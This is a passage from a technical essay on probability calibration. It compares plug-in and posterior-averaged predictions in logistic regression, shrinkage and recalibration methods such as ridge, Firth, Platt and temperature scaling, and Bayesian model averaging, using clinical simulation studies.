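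Murphy also fixed the true log-odds to see where each method went wrong. In one example with 8 features and 12 cases per class, the true log-odds were 7.5, or odds of about 1,800 to 1. The plug-in log-odds averaged 12.7, or 325,000 to 1. The averaged method understated the log-odds by 25%, giving odds of about 280 to 1. It slightly overstated most small log-odds, so it made predictions less extreme mainly in cases that were already clear. Squared error in log-odds gives such cases a lot of weight. Confusing log-odds of 10 with 12 adds the same squared error as confusing 0 with 2, although the first mistake changes the probability by less than 0.0001 and the second by 0.38.

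With 8 cases in one class and 40 in the other, both the plain plug-in and the averaged method misclassified considerably more cases from the smaller class. The smaller class's mean is less certain, so averaging spreads that class's density over a larger volume and lowers it near the centre. With 16 features, this multiplies the smaller class's odds by about 0.48. After removing this factor, Murphy slightly preferred the averaged estimate to the corrected plug-in. When one class's covariance matrix was a multiple of the other's, he preferred the corrected plug-in.

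### Four priors and a measure of clinical value

Sadatsafavi and Riley tested this more directly for logistic regression. They fitted models under four priors and computed a plug-in and a marginalised prediction from each. Both predictions used the same Laplace approximation, so any difference between them under the same prior comes from averaging alone.

Under the flat prior, the plug-in prediction is the maximum likelihood one. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of

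Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

which is the curvature that the training cases contribute to the posterior. Since pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest at one half, this prior pulls predictions towards one half. David Firth proposed it for logistic regression in 1993 to reduce the small-sample bias of maximum likelihood. It has no strength for the analyst to choose, and it acts on the intercept as well as the coefficients.

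The log-F prior gives each coefficient θⱼ a density proportional to

e^(mθⱼ/2) / (1 + e^(θⱼ))^m

where a larger m means stronger shrinkage towards zero. Sadatsafavi and Riley used m = 2, which is the density that the coin's uniform prior had on the log-odds scale. It puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/39 and 39. An analyst can impose it with ordinary software by adding two invented patients for each predictor, one with the event and one without. Both have a 1 for that predictor and a 0 for everything else, including the intercept. The intercept itself therefore escapes the shrinkage.

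The Gaussian prior also does not shrink the intercept. After the analyst puts the predictors on a common scale, the prior centres every other coefficient on zero with the same precision λ. λ is estimated from the data, and the approximate posterior allows for uncertainty about it.

Sadatsafavi and Riley's main measure was net benefit, which values the treatment decisions that follow from a model. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at least z, then

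net benefit = [true positives − false positives × z/(1 − z)] / number of patients

A true positive is a treated patient who would have had the event, and a false positive is a treated patient who would not have. At a threshold of 2%, one true positive offsets 49 false positives. Sadatsafavi and Riley standardised the model's net benefit by subtracting that of the better default policy, either treating everyone or treating no one, and dividing by the event rate. A score of 0 means the model does no better than the default, and a negative score means it does worse. If 7% of patients would die, a score of 0.022 at the 2% threshold is equivalent to sparing 75 in every 1,000 patients an unnecessary treatment without missing anyone who would die.

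### Heart-attack patients from GUSTO-I

The first set of simulations used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of emergency treatments for heart attacks. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7.0%) died within 30 days. The models predicted death from seven variables: age, pulse, systolic blood pressure, a previous heart attack, the severity of heart failure, and two indicators for the location of the damage. Sadatsafavi and Riley drew 500 training samples of each size (250, 500 and 1,000 patients) and tested every model on the roughly 40,000 patients left out.

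They also converted each gain from averaging into an equivalent sample size, the number of patients a plug-in model with the same prior would need to match the averaged model's net benefit. They read this number off a learning curve fitted to the results at the three sample sizes and to the net benefit of a model trained on all the patients. The table gives the results at the 2% threshold.

| Prior | Plug-in net benefit, 250 patients | Averaged net benefit, 250 patients | Equivalent of 250 | Equivalent of 500 | Equivalent of 1,000 |
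|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −0.019 | 0.022 | 520 | 836 | 1,392 |
| Jeffreys | 0.014 | 0.021 | 327 | 563 | 1,132 |
| Log-F | 0.007 | 0.024 | 401 | 627 | 1,120 |
| Gaussian | 0.009 | 0.014 | 295 | 559 | 1,078 |

With a training sample of 250 patients, averaging under the flat prior helped more than doubling the sample would have. Under the Jeffreys prior, it helped as much as adding 77 patients. With 1,000 patients, the relative gain was much smaller for every prior. Averaging did better in all 36 combinations of prior, sample size and threshold, although in one the difference was too small to distinguish from simulation noise. Under the flat prior, the gain shrank quickly as the threshold rose. For a training sample of 250, the equivalent sample size fell from 520 at the 2% threshold to 369 at 5% and 273 at 10%.

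The figure of 520 is large mainly because the plug-in prediction with a flat prior performs so poorly. With 250 patients, its net benefit is −0.019, which is worse than treating everyone. Switching to the Jeffreys prior alone raises the net benefit to 0.014, averaging alone raises it to 0.022, and doing both gives 0.021, so the benefits of the two changes overlap almost completely. For an analyst who already uses the Jeffreys prior, averaging adds 0.008, equivalent to about 26 fewer unnecessary treatments per 1,000 patients.

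At the 10% threshold, the prior mattered more than averaging. Switching from a flat prior to the Jeffreys prior raised the plug-in score from 0.291 to 0.305, while averaging under the flat prior raised it to 0.298. Combining the Jeffreys prior with averaging gave 0.309. With 250 patients, averaging under the log-F prior gave the best result at all three thresholds.

*Simulation-based Regularized Logistic Regression* (2010) also favors averaging but isolates its effect less cleanly. It compares Bayesian posterior means with MAP estimates in logistic regressions with 9, 100 and 1,000 predictors, using expected log likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed. The Bayesian version seemed preferable throughout, but the difference became harder to see as the number of predictors grew. The MAP version also fixed the penalty strength at its most probable value, so not all of the difference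 is due to uncertainty about the coefficients.

### Higher squared error under the flat prior

When the training sample in GUSTO-I was small, the averaged predictions under the flat prior had a higher mean squared error than the plug-in predictions, a difference that net benefit does not show. Averaging over a correct posterior cannot raise the expected squared error, so the approximate posterior was flawed.

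Separation is a likely cause. Only 3.5% of patients had damage in the location coded as "other", which is about nine patients in a sample of 250. If these patients die at the overall rate of 7%, about 54% of samples contain no death among them. The maximum likelihood coefficient for that location is then infinitely negative, and the finite value that software returns has a very large standard error. For example, if the logit is −15 and its standard error is 1,000, the plug-in risk is almost 0 and the averaged risk is 0.49. Both are bad estimates of 7%, but the averaged risk has the larger expected squared error, 0.24 compared with 0.07.

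At a 2% threshold, however, a patient with a 7% risk should receive treatment. The averaged risk of 0.49 leads to that decision, while the plug-in risk of 0 leaves the patient untreated. On these assumptions, this rare category would account for about a third of the flat prior's gain in net benefit at that threshold. An analyst could therefore see a large clinical gain from averaging even though some of the averaged probabilities are badly wrong.

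Sadatsafavi and Riley recommend a proper prior (one whose total probability is finite) unless the sample is very large. The Jeffreys and log-F priors both keep the estimates finite in smaller samples.

### Synthetic patients and the trade between slope and total

In the second set of simulations, Sadatsafavi and Riley generated the patients, so they knew every true risk. The training data had 2.5, 5 or 10 events per variable (the expected number of events divided by the number of predictors), and the event rate was 5, 15 or 30%. The true and fitted models each had 5, 10 or 30 predictors, and the two numbers could differ. Sadatsafavi and Riley drew the true coefficients from a double exponential distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian, to avoid giving the Gaussian prior an unfair advantage. They ran 4,500 simulations in total.

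With few events per variable, averaging moved the calibration slope towards 1 and reduced the information loss, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted risks from the true ones. Squared error and discrimination differed little between the methods. However, the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) fell about 0.05 further from 1, roughly as much as the slope improved. The ratio was lowest for averaging under the Jeffreys prior, where both the prior and the averaging pull predicted risks towards one half, but its median stayed above 0.9.

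Sadatsafavi and Riley advise modellers not to "fixate" on the O/E ratio, because a model can predict the total number of events exactly and still make extreme predictions for individuals. Their advice is reasonable for treatment decisions, but a wrong total is still a calibration error, and averaging does not always cause one. The calibration theorem implies that exact averaging under a matching prior gets the total right in expectation, so the shift in these simulations must come from the priors, the Laplace approximation or the mismatch between some of the fitted and true models.

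The simulations also give some evidence about where each posterior is centred. With 2.5 events per variable, the plug-in risk under the flat prior was too low for about 58% of the simulated people, judged against the same model fitted to the whole population. Averaging raises most risks when events are uncommon, so it partly corrects this error. Under the Jeffreys prior, only 48% of plug-in risks were too low, so raising them was more likely to overshoot.

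The effect on net benefit depended on the threshold. Sadatsafavi and Riley set thresholds at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the true risks. The table gives the results at 2.5 events per variable.

| Prior | Lower quartile, plug-in | Lower quartile, averaged | Median, plug-in | Median, averaged | Upper quartile, plug-in | Upper quartile, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −0.036 | −0.014 | 0.046 | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
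| Jeffreys | −0.017 | −0.005 | 0.057 | 0.062 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Log-F | −0.025 | −0.010 | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| Gaussian | −0.007 | −0.002 | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.096 |

With the threshold at the lower quartile, a plug-in model with the Jeffreys prior would have needed 3.9 events per variable to do as well as the averaged model did with 2.5. At the upper quartile, averaging lowered net benefit under all four priors. A general rise in predicted risks would produce this pattern, because it would reduce undertreatment at a low threshold but push too many patients over a high one. With 10 events per variable, the two methods never differed by more than 0.002.

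The Laplace approximation may cause part of the loss at the upper quartile. Sadatsafavi and Riley also fitted a model with a Gaussian prior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the exact posterior. At that threshold, its averaged predictions scored 0.105, better than any entry in the table. When events are rare, the posterior of a logit tends to have a longer negative tail. The Laplace approximation omits that tail, as it did for the coin, and makes the averaged risk too high. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two versions also handled λ differently.

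### A patient near the threshold

Sadatsafavi and Riley illustrate the methods with a fictional patient called Sam, a 61-year-old who has had a first heart attack, with a pulse of 100 and a systolic blood pressure of 83. They fitted the models to 500 GUSTO-I patients, of whom 27 had died. Under the Jeffreys prior, Sam's plug-in risk is 3.6%, or a logit of about −3.3. The 95% interval for the risk is 1.3% to 9.1%, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.52 on the logit scale. By the approximation ½σ″(μ)s², the averaged risk is about 0.4 percentage points higher, at 4.0%. If the treatment threshold is 4%, a doctor would treat Sam based on the averaged risk but not the plug-in risk.

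| Prior | Plug-in risk | Averaged risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Jeffreys | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Log-F | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Gaussian | 4.4% | 4.8% |

Averaging raises Sam's estimated risk by 0.4 percentage points under every prior, but replacing the flat prior with the Gaussian one raises it by 1.2. The estimate is below the threshold with the flat prior and above it with the Gaussian prior, whether or not the doctor averages.

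## Can a shrunken or recalibrated point estimate do as well?

Replacing the flat prior with a Gaussian one changed Sam's estimated risk three times as much as averaging did. This supports a serious objection to marginalisation. Plug-in predictions from small samples are too extreme mainly because the fitted weights are too large, and an analyst can shrink them with a penalty or divide the logits by a suitable number after fitting. Both remedies keep a single parameter setting and avoid the integral. But the right penalty or divisor is hard to find when data are scarce.

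### Penalties as priors

Penalised logistic regression finds the θ that maximises

ln p(D | θ) − penalty(θ)

If the penalty is −ln p(θ), the penalized log-likelihood equals the log posterior density up to a constant, so maximizing it gives the MAP estimate under the prior p(θ). Ridge regression uses the penalty (λ/2) Σⱼ θⱼ², which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ for each coefficient. The lasso uses λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, which corresponds to a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak at zero leads the lasso to set some coefficients to exactly zero. Firth's penalty corresponds to the Jeffreys prior.

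Uniform shrinkage is simpler still. The analyst multiplies every maximum likelihood coefficient by the same factor S, then re-estimates the intercept so that the predicted number of events matches the observed number. The analyst can estimate S by bootstrap, refitting the model to many resampled training sets, computing each refitted model's calibration slope on the original data, and averaging the slopes.

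### The right amount of shrinkage is hard to estimate

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model with each candidate λ on part of the training data, compute the log loss on the rest, repeat with different parts held out, and keep the λ with the lowest total loss. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021) show in *To tune or not to tune* how unstable this choice can be, using two simulated datasets of 100 patients and one yes-or-no predictor. In both datasets, 9 of the 80 patients with the predictor had the event. Among the other 20, nobody had it in the first dataset and one patient had it in the second.

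The ridge penalty λ was tuned by leaving out one patient at a time and trying values from 0.000001 to 100. In the first dataset, an unpenalised model correctly gave each left-out patient without the predictor a risk of zero, so any shrinkage made those predictions worse. Cross-validation therefore selected the smallest λ, and the coefficient was practically infinite. In the second dataset, one patient without the predictor had the event, and the unpenalised model gave that patient a risk of zero when left out. Only heavy shrinkage reduced the resulting loss, so cross-validation selected the largest λ, which gave a coefficient of 0.06. The true coefficient was 1. Firth's penalty, which for a single yes-or-no predictor amounts to adding half a patient to each of the four groups, gave 1.7 in the first dataset and 0.55 in the second. A ridge penalty fixed in advance at λ = 2, which expresses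 the belief that an odds ratio probably lies between 1/4 and 4, gave 1.54 and 0.65.

In larger simulations, Šinkovec and colleagues found that the tuned values of λ were negatively correlated with the best values. A likely reason is that when a predictor looks too strong by chance, it needs more shrinkage, but cross-validation selects less because the predictor looks strong.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, measured the uncertainty in the shrinkage factor S for a linear model that predicts blood pressure from seven variables. With 262 patients, the bootstrap estimate was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With 50 patients, it was 0.78, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.21. The second interval includes both 0.5, which would halve the coefficients, and 1, which would leave them unchanged. They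 also simulated yes-or-no outcomes with 20 predictors, 15 of them irrelevant. At the smallest sample sizes, calibration slopes ranged from about 0 to 5 for some methods. With a slope of 5, events given a probability of 60% happen about 88% of the time.

The table combines two other simulation studies. *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* (Rahman and Sultana, 2017) used five weak predictors and samples of 67 patients, about ten of whom had the event. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* (Martin, Riley and colleagues, 2021) used ten predictors, five of them irrelevant, and samples of 898 patients, the size a standard formula recommends.

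| Method | 67 patients, mean slope (standard deviation) | 898 patients, median slope (central 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.37 (0.28) | 0.89 (0.71 to 1.15) |
| Firth | 0.41 (0.30) | 0.90 (0.72 to 1.16) |
| Log-F, m = 2 | 0.42 (0.30) | – |
| Bootstrap uniform shrinkage | – | 0.99 (0.78 to 1.34) |
| Lasso, tuned | – | 1.09 (0.80 to 1.55) |
| Ridge, tuned | 1.03 (0.85) | 1.04 (0.81 to 1.44) |

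With 67 patients, ridge's average slope was nearly perfect, but the standard deviation was 0.85, so individual models were often badly overconfident or underconfident. The root mean square distance of the slope from 1 was 0.85 for ridge and 0.69 for maximum likelihood. Ridge also failed to converge in up to 40% of the samples, and the averages exclude those samples. Firth and log-F were more stable but left most of the overconfidence. They did better when Rahman and Sultana made the predictors stronger, with average slopes of 0.83 and 0.89, compared with 0.66 for maximum likelihood.

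Even with 898 patients, the ridge slopes ranged widely. Martin and colleagues still recommend penalising, but advise modellers to repeat the whole procedure on bootstrap samples and report the spread of the slopes. The slope also depends on the tuning rule. In their models of hospital death, fitted to 2,590 intensive-care patients, ridge with the usual cross-validation had a corrected slope of 1.06. A popular alternative, which accepts a stronger penalty if its error is within one standard error of the minimum, gave a slope of 1.83.

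### Better tuning

Part of the problem is that ten-fold cross-validation fits each model on only 90% of the data. Smaller samples need stronger penalties, so the chosen λ tends to be too large for the full dataset. In *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024) correct this by resampling the data with replacement to a size of 10n/9 before cross-validation, so that each training part contains n cases. They repeat this 100 times and choose the λ with the lowest average loss.

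In a simulation with 900 patients and 12 predictors, this raised the chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 to about 65%, compared with 46% for maximum likelihood. Bootstrap uniform shrinkage did equally well. With 680 patients, the chance was 53%, compared with 35% for maximum likelihood. These gains are useful, but even at the recommended sample size about a third of the models missed that range. Pavlou and colleagues advise using Firth's penalty instead when the data are separable.

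van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025), in *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, point out that a single penalty shrinks strong predictors as much as weak ones. Their alternative is a Bayesian model in which each coefficient has its own prior variance, which the data can adjust. They tested it on logistic regressions with five predictors and 100 cases. It was better calibrated than Firth's penalty when the predictors were weak and about as good when they were moderate or strong. Ridge with λ fixed at 2 shrank strong predictors too much. The comparison covered only 50 training sets per setting, and it changed the prior along with the method of estimation, so it says little about averaging itself.

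### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Recalibration leaves the fitted weights alone and adjusts the outputs. For Platt scaling, the analyst fits a classifier on part of the data and computes its logit u for every case in the held-out part. A second logistic regression, with u as its only feature, then gives the corrected probability

σ(Au + B)

A controls how extreme the predictions are, and B moves them all up or down. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an adjustment that John Platt included to limit overfitting. Instead of 1 and 0, the second regression uses the target (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for the N₊ cases with the event and 1/(N₋ + 2) for the N₋ cases without it. With three positive cases, their target is 0.8, which is also the marginalised prediction for a coin after three heads in three tosses. The standard recalibration method therefore already contains a little averaging.

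Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single parameter, the temperature T, chosen to minimize log loss on the held-out cases. In the classifier that predicted 0.9 and 0.1 for events with frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, the calibration slope was 0.63. The best temperature is the reciprocal of that slope, 1.58, which turns the predictions into 0.8 and 0.2. This link between slope and temperature is general. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a calibration test that David Cox proposed in 1958, in which the inverse temperature measures whether probabilities vary too much or too little.

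They prove that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T and has a unique minimum if the classifier makes at least one error on the held-out cases. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the recalibrated predictions become certain. This can easily happen in small samples. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no errors on 20 cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, or smoothing the labels.

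Temperature scaling also cannot move a probability across 0.5. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which small language models' stated confidence was near-total but their accuracy was near chance. For one model, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030 because its intercept, B, can lower every prediction.

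### Splitting 100 labelled cases

Suppose an analyst has 100 labelled cases and ten features. The true logit is x₁, which has variance 1, and the other nine features have no effect. As in the earlier example with 24 irrelevant features, assume that the coefficient of x₁ is estimated exactly. Fitting on all 100 cases gives each irrelevant coefficient a standard error of about 0.22. The fitted logits then have variance 1 + 9 × 0.22² ≈ 1.44, and the calibration slope is about 0.66. Dividing every logit by 1.5 would correct the logits on average, but the analyst does not know this number.

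Holding out 20 cases to estimate the slope leaves only 80 for fitting the classifier, so its coefficients are noisier and its slope falls to 0.61. The slope estimate from the 20 held-out cases also has a standard error of about 0.43, so it could easily lead to no correction or to one that nearly erases the predictions. In large-sample theory, estimating one parameter from m cases adds about 1/(2m) to the expected log loss, or 0.025 here.

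| Use of the 100 cases | True slope | Standard error of estimated slope | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit on 100, no correction | 0.66 | – | 0.64 |
| Fit on 80, temperature from 20 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fit on 50, temperature from 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Fit on 100, true slope known | 0.66 | 0 | 0.63 |

Both splits do worse than no correction. Platt scaling would do even worse, because it estimates two parameters. The last row is the target for methods such as bootstrap shrinkage, ridge and averaging, which fit on all the cases and take their correction from resampling or a prior. Splitting would be more worthwhile if the classifier were much more overconfident.

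Alasalmi and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They held out 10% of the training data for recalibration, which came to between 64 and 138 cases in six real datasets and about 18 in an artificial one. Platt designed his scaling method for support vector machines, but it did not improve one on any of the real datasets. On the artificial dataset, it raised the mean squared distance from the true probabilities from 0.039 to 0.074. A Gaussian process classifier, which averages over its posterior and needs no held-out data, had the lowest log loss on five of the six real datasets. However, it is a different model, and on three of them its squared error was higher than that of the best recalibrated classifier.

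Recalibration needs more labels when it fits more parameters. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a separate correction for each type of decision. A temperature was nearly as good with 10 labels per type as with 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels and ended with an average ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.078 for the temperature.

### A frequentist correction that also averages

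Yufan Li and Pragya Sur, in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, derive the correction that Platt scaling would find with unlimited held-out data. They assume Gaussian features with a known covariance matrix, which unlabelled data can supply. The event has probability σ(w·x), where w is the true weight vector and σ is a known, continuous link function. They scale w so that the true score w·x has variance 1, so the link function must also include the strength of the relationship. The fitted weights ŵ can come from ridge-penalised logistic regression or many other convex losses and penalties.

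Let u = ŵ·x be the fitted score of a new case and r the standard deviation of u over new cases. Let θ be the angle between ŵ and w, measured so that cos θ is the correlation between the fitted and true scores. The angular prediction is

f(u) = E[ σ( cos θ · u/r + sin θ · Z ) ]

where the average is over a standard Gaussian variable Z. Bai and colleagues used this expression to measure overconfidence, since it gives the frequency of events among new cases with fitted score u. Li and Sur use it as the prediction itself, which is therefore calibrated if the angle is known. For example, take a logistic link, r = 2 and an angle of 60 degrees. A fitted logit of 3 has a plug-in probability of 0.95 and an angular prediction of 0.66. At 90 degrees the fitted weights carry no information, and every case gets the base rate.

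This frequentist correction averages over Gaussian noise in the logit, as a marginalised prediction under a Laplace approximation does. Here the noise is the variation in true scores among cases with the same fitted score, so no prior over the weights is needed.

Li and Sur prove that the calibration error tends to zero at every probability when the numbers of cases and features grow in proportion and the analyst estimates θ consistently. They also prove that no other function of the fitted score comes closer to the true probabilities in expected squared error, Kullback–Leibler divergence or any other Bregman divergence. This is because f(u) is the conditional mean of the true probability given u.

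Their theorem on Platt scaling assumes a probit link, σ(x) = Φ(ax + b). The exact probit integral then gives f(u) = σ(A\*u + B\*), with

A\* = cos θ / (r √(1 + a² sin²θ))

B\* = (b/a) · (1/√(1 + a² sin²θ) − 1)

This is already a Platt correction. As the held-out set grows, with the training set fixed, Platt's estimates of A and B converge to A\* and B\*, and the corrected probabilities converge to f(u) uniformly in u. A logistic link satisfies the assumption only approximately. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and 2,000 features, Platt scaling on a large held-out set gave A = 0.34 and B = −0.15, close to the theoretical 0.30 and −0.16. With 100 held-out cases, Platt scaling failed to calibrate the classifier.

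The angular method can estimate the size of cos θ from the training cases and needs a few held-out cases only to determine its sign. With 100 held-out cases, the sign was wrong in 0.89% of simulations. But the estimate was unstable on features from real datasets, so there Li and Sur simulated the labels and used the true angle, which an analyst would not know in practice. Across six such datasets, the ECE was 0.12 to 0.17 without correction and 0.01 to 0.03 with the angular method. With Platt scaling, it was 0.02 to 0.09 using 100 extra labels and 0.02 to 0.07 using 500.

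### Uncertainty that varies between cases

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and the angular method are global corrections, because they give the same probability to any two cases with the same fitted logit. Suppose two patients have a fitted logit of 3. One resembles the training patients and has a logit variance of 0.25, while the other has unusual features and a variance of 4. Averaging over the uncertainty in their logits gives probabilities of 0.947 and 0.870. If the posterior is sound and the two kinds of patient are equally common, the best global correction gives both 0.91.

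That prediction is calibrated, since 91% of the combined group has the event, but its refinement is worse. Within this group, the global correction's expected Brier score is 0.0015 higher than that of the marginalised predictions, and its log loss is 0.009 higher. A rule that requires a probability above 0.9 would treat the two patients alike under the global correction but differently under averaging. A ridge or Firth estimate has the same limitation, because its plug-in prediction depends only on the fitted logit. Mattei and Loureiro note that some researchers have trained neural networks to output a separate temperature for each input. However, fitting such a network takes more labelled data than fitting one number.

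A global correction loses more when the logit variance differs more between cases. If the posterior uncertainty is equal and independent across coefficients, this variance is proportional to the sum of the squared features. For d independent standard Gaussian features, the sum has a standard deviation of √(2/d) times its mean, which is 4% with 1,000 features and 63% with five. In the high-dimensional setting of Li and Sur, nearly all new cases are therefore about equally uncertain, and a global correction loses little. Averaging case by case can help more when a model has only a few predictors, especially for patients unlike those in the training data.

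## What does averaging over different models add?

Averaging over coefficients keeps the list of predictors fixed. But analysts often choose the predictors by looking at the data, and several lists may fit about equally well. Bayesian model averaging treats the choice of model as uncertain and averages over the candidate models as well.

### Marginal likelihoods as weights

Let M₁, …, M_K be the candidate models. The averaged prediction is

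p(y | x, D) = Σₖ p(y | x, Mₖ, D) · p(Mₖ | D)

The first factor is the marginalised prediction of model k. The second is the model's posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability p(Mₖ) times its marginal likelihood:

p(D | Mₖ) = ∫ p(D | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ

This is the likelihood averaged over the prior, which is the model's probability for the training outcomes before any of them are observed. If the list contains the true model and the priors are right, the calibration theorem also applies to this sum.

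Suppose a study has 20 patients. Six of the ten smokers had the event, and so did two of the ten non-smokers. Model A gives everyone the same risk, with a uniform prior. Model B gives smokers and non-smokers separate risks, each with its own uniform prior. Under a uniform prior, the average likelihood of h events among n patients is h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!, so

p(D | A) = 8! · 12!/21! = 3.8 × 10⁻⁷

p(D | B) = (6! · 4!/11!) · (2! · 8!/11!) = 8.7 × 10⁻⁷

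The data favour model B by 2.3 to 1. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, their weights are now 70% and 30%.

| Prediction | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Model B, plug-in | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Model B, marginalised | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Model A, marginalised | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Average over both models | 0.30 | 0.53 |

For non-smokers, averaging over the models changes the prediction by as much as averaging over model B's parameters did. Averaging over the models moves the prediction towards the other model's prediction, which isn't necessarily one half.

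At its best-fitting risks, model B makes the data 5.6 times as probable as model A does. Its advantage in marginal likelihood is smaller because its prior also covers many pairs of risks that fit badly. Marginal likelihoods therefore penalise extra parameters automatically. A common shortcut, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), approximates ln p(D | M) by the maximum log-likelihood minus (d/2) ln n, where d is the number of parameters. Here it favours model B by only 1.3 to 1.

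Averaging over models that use different sets of predictors is also a kind of shrinkage, because it is equivalent to fitting one large model whose prior gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero.

### Choosing one model and ignoring the search

With 15 candidate predictors, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets of predictors. A stepwise procedure picks one by adding or removing predictors according to significance tests. The analyst then usually reports the coefficients and standard errors as though that set had been fixed in advance.

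Suppose a study has 100 patients, half of whom have the event, and 20 independent predictors with variance 1, none of which has any effect. Each coefficient, fitted alone, has a standard error of about 0.2. At least one predictor is significant at the 5% level in 64% of such samples, and the largest of the 20 coefficients is typically about 0.42 in size. A patient two standard deviations above average on that predictor then gets a plug-in risk of 0.70, although the true risk is 0.50.

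Averaging over the chosen model's parameters lowers the patient's predicted risk only to 0.69, because the standard error of 0.2 doesn't reflect the choice among 20 predictors. Suppose the analyst instead averages over 21 models, one for each predictor and one with none, using equal prior probabilities for the models and a standard Gaussian prior for each coefficient. The chosen model then gets about a fifth of the weight, and the predicted risk falls to about 0.54 if the patient's other predictors are at their average values.

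Searching for significant predictors also exaggerates real effects. If a predictor's true coefficient is 0.2 and its standard error is also 0.2, it passes a 5% significance test only when its estimate is at least 0.39 in absolute value, about twice the true value. Li's correction for discarded features addresses the same problem.

### Evidence from liver disease and body fat

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warn in *Bayesian model averaging*, the standard introduction, that ignoring the selection step leads to overconfident inferences and riskier decisions than people realise. Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006) summarise the 1999 paper's examples in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*, including one that used a Mayo Clinic trial of a drug for primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. The analysis excluded eight patients with missing values, leaving 304, of whom 123 died,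 and considered 15 candidate predictors, including the treatment.

The analysts modelled survival time with Cox regression, which estimates how each predictor multiplies the risk of dying at any moment. The stepwise procedure chose the model with the highest posterior probability, but that probability was only 17%. A model that two earlier researchers had selected had a posterior probability of 5%. Edema (swelling from retained fluid) was highly significant in the stepwise model, with a p-value of 0.007, but the posterior averaged over models gave a 16% probability that its coefficient was zero.

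Hoeting and colleagues split the data at random into a fitting half and a test half, each with 61 deaths. They scored the predictions with a form of log loss. For each death in the test half, they took minus the logarithm of the predicted probability that this patient, out of all those still at risk, would be the one to die, and they summed the results. Model averaging scored best at 217.1, compared with 220.7 for the stepwise model and 221.6 for the single most probable model. The gain over the stepwise model is 3.6, or 0.059 per death, which means that averaging gave the patients who died a probability about 6% higher.

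They also sorted the test patients into three risk groups. Of the patients model averaging placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% for the stepwise model and 72% for the most probable model. David Draper, in a comment published with Hoeting and colleagues' paper, called the result "hardly a rousing victory". The death rates come from a single random split, and he calculated standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points for them. He thought many splits would probably produce a statistically significant difference, but a small one in practical terms. The risk scores used a point estimate of the coefficients within each model, so any gain came from averaging over lists of predictors, not over parameters.

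The other example, predicting body fat from 13 measurements such as weight and wrist circumference, is closer to a test of calibration, though the outcome is continuous. Three standard selection methods all chose the same eight predictors, but the most probable model had only 14% of the posterior probability, and the top ten together had 57%. The 90% prediction intervals from a single selected model contained fewer than 90% of the new observations.

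As the simplest alternative to selecting predictors, Draper fitted all 13 by least squares to the same half of the data, about 140 people. The 90% intervals contained 86.4% of the remaining observations, with a standard error of 3.3 points. This was better than any of the selection methods but no better than model averaging. When he simulated a dataset ten times as large with the same means and covariances, coverage rose to 89.2%. As with averaging over parameters, the benefit of averaging over models depends on having few observations per predictor.

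### The width of the parameter priors

Widening an already wide prior usually has almost no effect on a single model's predictions, but it can completely change the model's weight in an average over several models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1 and has a Gaussian prior with a scale of 10. Increasing the scale to 100 hardly changes the estimate, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly ten.

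A small logistic regression example shows how averaging over models changes a prediction. One model has no predictors and gives everyone a risk of 0.5. The other adds one feature, whose coefficient has an estimate of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.4. The coefficient's prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The two models have equal prior probability. The table gives predictions for a patient with a feature value of 2, assuming the coefficient's likelihood is Gaussian.

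| τ | Risk from the larger model | Weight of the larger model | Risk averaged over both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 85% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 48% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 8% | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 1% | 0.50 |

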